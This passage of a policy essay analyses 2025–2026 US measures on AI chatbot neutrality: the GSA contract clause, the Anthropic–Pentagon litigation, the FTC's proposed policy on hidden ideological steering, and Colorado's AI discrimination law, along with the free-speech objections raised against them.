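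The groups' most important complaint was that the draft demanded unbiased models while naming particular viewpoints as disfavoured, which they argued made it impossible to comply with both provisions. In principle, a vendor could comply with both, because a ban on favouring DEI does not oblige a model to oppose it. Problems are more likely to arise in enforcement. If a user asks whether unconscious-bias training works, a neutral answer will include any evidence that it does. An official who has read that DEI is a "destructive" ideology might count that evidence as a violation, and would probably be less strict about an answer that left it out.

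Another term in the draft made neutrality harder to achieve by barring models from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Declining to answer is one of the simplest ways for a chatbot to stay out of a political argument, but a vendor whose policy was to decline such questions could have broken the clause by following that policy.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to Brookings, Bailey alleged that the answers appeared to disregard "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion. Bailey was not enforcing the federal order, but a federal contracting officer could similarly treat a chatbot's opinion as a violation of the order's truth-seeking principle.

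Vagueness is a good reason to rewrite the rule, but it is less clear that it makes the rule unconstitutional. Brookings cites Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning about vague laws, but that came in a criminal sentencing case. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law directing a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded arts grants. The Court accepted that such wording might be too vague for a criminal statute, but thought imprecision less serious when the government is handing out money. A vendor has more at stake than an artist who is denied a grant, however, because it may have to pay for removing its model and may face a fraud claim if it misstates its compliance with a requirement that the contract labels "material".

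### What remains in the GSA clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026 and kept the neutrality terms. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that technology companies objected as well as civil-liberties groups. GSA removed most of the neutrality terms from the final version, released at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that GSA had dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. GSA also kept the order's wording on acknowledging uncertainty.

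The final clause also caps a vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model at 25 per cent of an order's value if the government terminates that order for cause. But GSA widened the government's power to suspend a model. Under the June draft the government could suspend one until the vendor fixed its performance, and now it can do so at any time. The government may also run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said could mean very different things to different people. In an interview for Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), McSherry worried that it might be code for a decision that certain content is ideological and that the government won't work with companies that produce it.

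That headline came from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, who was relieved to see the principles mostly gone and thought the change showed how unworkable they were. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said the clause still left an official some room to coerce a vendor, though less than before. Their relief seems justified for the clause itself, since GSA has taken the neutrality requirement out of its standard text. However, vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles if the government asks, and Vought's memorandum still requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts.

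The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or writes it into regulation. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November and begin formal rulemaking later, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### The Anthropic ruling

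Nobody appears to have challenged the 2025 order in court. The companies best placed to sue are the ones that want federal contracts, and OpenAI announced that it already complied with the order. The closest thing to a test is a dispute about military uses of AI.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. Calvert (2026) explained in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that the company's free-speech claim depended on the allegation that the government was punishing it for stating its views on safety publicly and sticking to them.

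On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic, striking down one of the two designations and blocking both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model, according to the Associated Press' *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). The government's own conduct also counted against it, because days before the sanctions Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and just afterwards the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company.

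On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering asking the full appeals court to review its loss.

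Neither decision settles whether the 2025 order is valid. The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not the political slant of its answers. Hegseth also told other companies not to deal with Anthropic, which goes well beyond declining to buy a product. The appeals court's deference may not carry over to ordinary purchases, such as a pensions chatbot, where a judge would have less reason to defer to officials. When the court declined earlier in the case to block the designation, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

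Lin's reasoning would be most useful to a vendor that criticised the order publicly and then lost its existing contracts. The Supreme Court has protected contractors in that position since *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), where a rubbish haulier said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its board. But a vendor that lost a contract because its model failed a neutrality test would have to show that the model's design was protected speech. Guariglia (2026) noted in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for EFF, that Lin did not decide even the related question of whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected.

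## The 2026 proposal to treat hidden ideological steering as consumer deception

Consumer-protection law gives officials a much broader way to challenge a chatbot's politics than the 2025 order does, because it covers nearly every company that sells to the public, while the order affects only companies that sell to the government. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, was the first to try this approach, in the July 2025 letters about chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might deceive consumers, but it is hard to argue that an opinion is deceptive.

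A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a more careful version of the same idea. The FTC would consider whether a company secretly designed its model to do something other than what it advertised, not whether a particular answer is offensive.

### How the proposal works

The proposal originated in Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the FTC to explain how federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, which it released on 1 July 2026. In the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

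The draft relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC's argument starts with how AI companies advertise. Anthropic markets Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such language that AI companies have promised the best output their technology and resources allow. It argues that consumers rely on this promise, citing a figure from Anthropic's research that over 90 per cent of users do not check the answers. A company therefore misleads consumers, in the FTC's view, if it trains its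 model to pursue some other objective without telling them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

Suppose a student asks what share of American judges in 1960 were women, and the developer has trained the model to inflate the figure to encourage girls to see law as open to them. If the developer advertises accuracy, the FTC would call this deceptive even though the motive is kind. Most of the critics would probably agree. If the model simply got the figure wrong, the FTC would not object, because it exempts errors caused by the technology's limits.

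The developer could also avoid liability by telling users what it had done. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the developer would have to "make clear" that it was prioritising objectives users had not requested and would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warned that a disclosure buried in the terms of service, or a single notice obscured by later marketing, may not be enough.

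The comment period closed on 31 July. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version or brought a case on this theory. A final statement would describe how the FTC intends to use Section 5, but it would not create new legal duties. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

### What have AI companies promised?

Some critics accept the principle but doubt that the FTC has shown that developers made any such promise. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the technology-policy group TechFreedom, agreed that people deserve to know when a developer has designed a model to pursue unexpected goals. But under the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception, slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. When an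 advertisement only implies a claim, the FTC usually needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood it that way. The figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how developers train them.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF added that the advertisements the FTC quotes make different promises. Someone who chooses Grok over Claude because xAI sells Grok as "unfiltered" and Anthropic sells Claude as "safe" already has some idea that developers make different choices. The groups support the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned specific claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

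The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect them to. It also admits in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". Developers therefore have little idea which objectives they must disclose. Sayyed suggested that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens. That seems sensible, since the draft's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

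The draft's examples are also one-sided. They include "equity", avoiding unequal effects on different groups, and "left-wing ideology". A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce legally unprotected content, but Sayyed pointed out that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from their objective. According to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, Anthropic appears in the footnotes more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias. Grok appears once, in a quoted advertisement, although Musk's adjustments to it are the best-documented case of the conduct the FTC describes.

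The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, including some from outside the left. R Street argued that the FTC would struggle to prove deception because most language models already carry disclosure statements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it absurd to judge a model's accuracy the same way as a dietary supplement's medical claims. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, also objected. But according to CyberScoop, America First Legal, which Trump's adviser Stephen Miller founded, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group argued that AI companies' advertising would not lead a reasonable consumer to expect "overwhelmingly liberal positions".

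### Is a developer like a newspaper editor?

The constitutional objection in the joint comment would remain even if the FTC produced a good survey. If the three groups are right about post-training, there is no unaltered model for the FTC to tell a developer to restore. This argument is strong for slant, because nobody can say how much space an unaltered model would give to gun rights. It is much weaker for the inflated figure about judges, which is wrong however the developer trained the model. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate.

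They rely most heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social-media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show and how to arrange them. It also said a state may not correct a perceived slant, because striking the right balance among private speakers is "no job for government". On this reading, the FTC can't require companies to make their chatbots more balanced, even if the chatbots lean left.

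The groups argue that few people would regard the proposal as ordinary consumer protection if it applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on this promise. Any paper that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer, and the agency would decide whether the disclaimer was good enough.

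The Court in *Moody* did not decide whether the same protection covers AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether a platform that leaves removal decisions to a language model is still making an expressive choice. A developer is in a similar position, because nobody at the company reads most of what its chatbot writes. But the FTC's policy targets only deliberate steering, and a deliberate instruction is what most resembles an editor's decision. The ACLU (2026) gave the example of OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, under which it should avoid gore and answer factual questions from reliable sources. The FTC made its policy fairer to developers by exempting honest errors, but the exemption also limited the policy to the choices with the strongest claim to First Amendment protection.

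### The disclaimer as compelled speech

The FTC's best reply is that developers could still sell a chatbot with any slant, progressive or conservative, provided buyers knew what they were getting. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment itself. This answers part of the newspaper comparison, because a newspaper that advertised "no paid articles" and secretly ran them could not easily invoke freedom of the press.

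How well the reply works depends on what a developer would have to disclose. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given the government some room to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. A rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts might qualify, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think it could survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and the developer would not have to take a side in any debate.

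The groups believe the FTC wants companies to announce that they have put an ideology ahead of accuracy. Many developers would sincerely deny doing this. A developer that trains its image generator to stop drawing nearly every judge as a man, for example, may think it has made the pictures more accurate. Forcing the developer to label its product as biased would make it repeat the government's opinion of that product, which is compelled speech. The ACLU cited a 2024 ruling in favour of Musk's company X, in which a federal appeals court objected to a California law that made platforms convey their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A Democratic state passed that law, so the precedent is useful against disclosure rules from either party.

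But the FTC has not prescribed any wording, so the groups may be assuming the worst. Sayyed thought the FTC could avoid the constitutional problem by expressly accepting accurate, factual disclosures. A developer could then write that it instructs its model to avoid racial stereotypes, without having to call this a distortion. This would be close to what the 2025 order already allows federal vendors to do, and much harder to attack as censorship.

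### Who would decide what is accurate?

If the FTC keeps the vague version, it may influence companies without winning a case. An investigation is expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong, so a developer might change its model to avoid one. This is jawboning, in which officials use threats or hints to change private speech without a formal legal command. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which the joint comment cites, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court still found its system unconstitutional. The FTC's draft is less direct because it doesn't identify any answers that a developer must remove.

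The groups' example of earlier FTC pressure is unconvincing. They suggest that an FTC inquiry into "censorship" by technology platforms helped persuade Meta to loosen its rules on hateful speech, but Meta announced its main changes in January 2025, a month before the inquiry opened.

The groups have better evidence that this administration would be a poor judge of facts. In April 2025 the White House accused Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official, of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was stolen. In July 2026 Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, would not tell a Senate committee who had won it. The groups also contrast the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's revised page on vaccines and autism with a World Health Organization review of 31 studies and five meta-analyses that found no causal link. If the FTC followed the administration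 on either question, it could treat a true answer as a distortion. A court would probably disagree, but the developer would have to be willing to fight the case.

The groups warn that under a different administration, the FTC could decide that a model's answers on climate science, vaccine safety or American history had deceived consumers, and could demand changes or disclaimers. They write that in that case "the analysis would be identical, and so would our opposition".

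This commits them to a position that some other critics of the 2025 order may not share. If a Democratic president's FTC pursued a company whose chatbot falsely told parents that the measles vaccine causes autism, the groups would still object, because they reject any government judge of truth, even on settled facts. They would allow an ordinary deception case if the company had falsely claimed, for example, that doctors reviewed every answer. Otherwise, they would leave rival companies, journalists and users to correct the error. Hickok's coalition, by contrast, asked the budget office to apply the government's accuracy standard to Grok. The two positions are compatible if the standard applies only to what the government buys, but critics who want officials to enforce accuracy on the open market can't also use the joint comment's main argument.

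### Anti-discrimination law and the Colorado dispute

Civil-rights groups have another reason to object. The FTC thinks companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate Section 5 (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. But these groups generally want governments to regulate biased AI, so they need to explain why an anti-discrimination rule doesn't also interfere with a developer's speech.

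The ACLU responds by distinguishing a model's speech from its use in conduct. A developer's choices about how a chatbot writes an essay on affirmative action are editorial, but the law can treat an employer's use of a model to reject job applicants like any other hiring decision. The ACLU relies on a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex, because discrimination in hiring is illegal commercial activity. It also cites a current lawsuit against Workday, in which the plaintiff blames the company's screening tools for rejections from more than 100 jobs.

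The ACLU also disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm, for example, promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would improve the recommendations. But some corrections do reduce accuracy, as when a lender adjusts accurate predictions of default to equalise approvals between groups. The ACLU's argument is weaker when it cites a survey in which 91 per cent of British adults thought AI should treat people fairly, because the survey measured what people in Britain want rather than what American consumers expect a product to do.

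Colorado's 2024 AI law offers a test of the ACLU's distinction. It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", and developers' duties could extend to their customers' foreseeable uses of a model. xAI sued on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, PPC Land reported. The legislature replaced the law in May.

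The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. In discrimination cases, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. Under the ACLU's distinction, nearly all of these rules regulate conduct. The FTC nevertheless thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one.

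The FTC's worry makes some sense for a general-purpose chatbot. If managers paste CVs into it and ask for a ranking, a developer that fears liability might retrain the whole model, which could also change what it writes in essays about hiring. EFF makes a similar argument about federal contracts, warning that changes made for one customer will reach everyone. But Colorado's limits on liability make such retraining less likely than it was under the 2024 law, because a developer that never offered its chatbot for hiring faces little risk under the new law.

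Each side therefore says the other's rules make companies alter what AI says. Some critics of the FTC think both accusations have merit. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, oppose the proposal in their public comment but agree that state laws raise free-speech problems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that thirty states, many of them conservative, regulate AI-generated fakes in elections. Those laws can also make a model refuse a user's request, and the groups doubt that the FTC will pursue them.

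The FTC's claim to override Colorado's law is the weakest part of its proposal. Federal law can displace a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Sayyed pointed out that a developer could adjust its model for Colorado and tell its users it had done so, which by the FTC's own account would not deceive them. The FTC might reply that such adjustments are hard to disclose fully, but a non-binding policy statement could not settle that question. Trump's December order separately called for legislation to preempt conflicting state AI laws.
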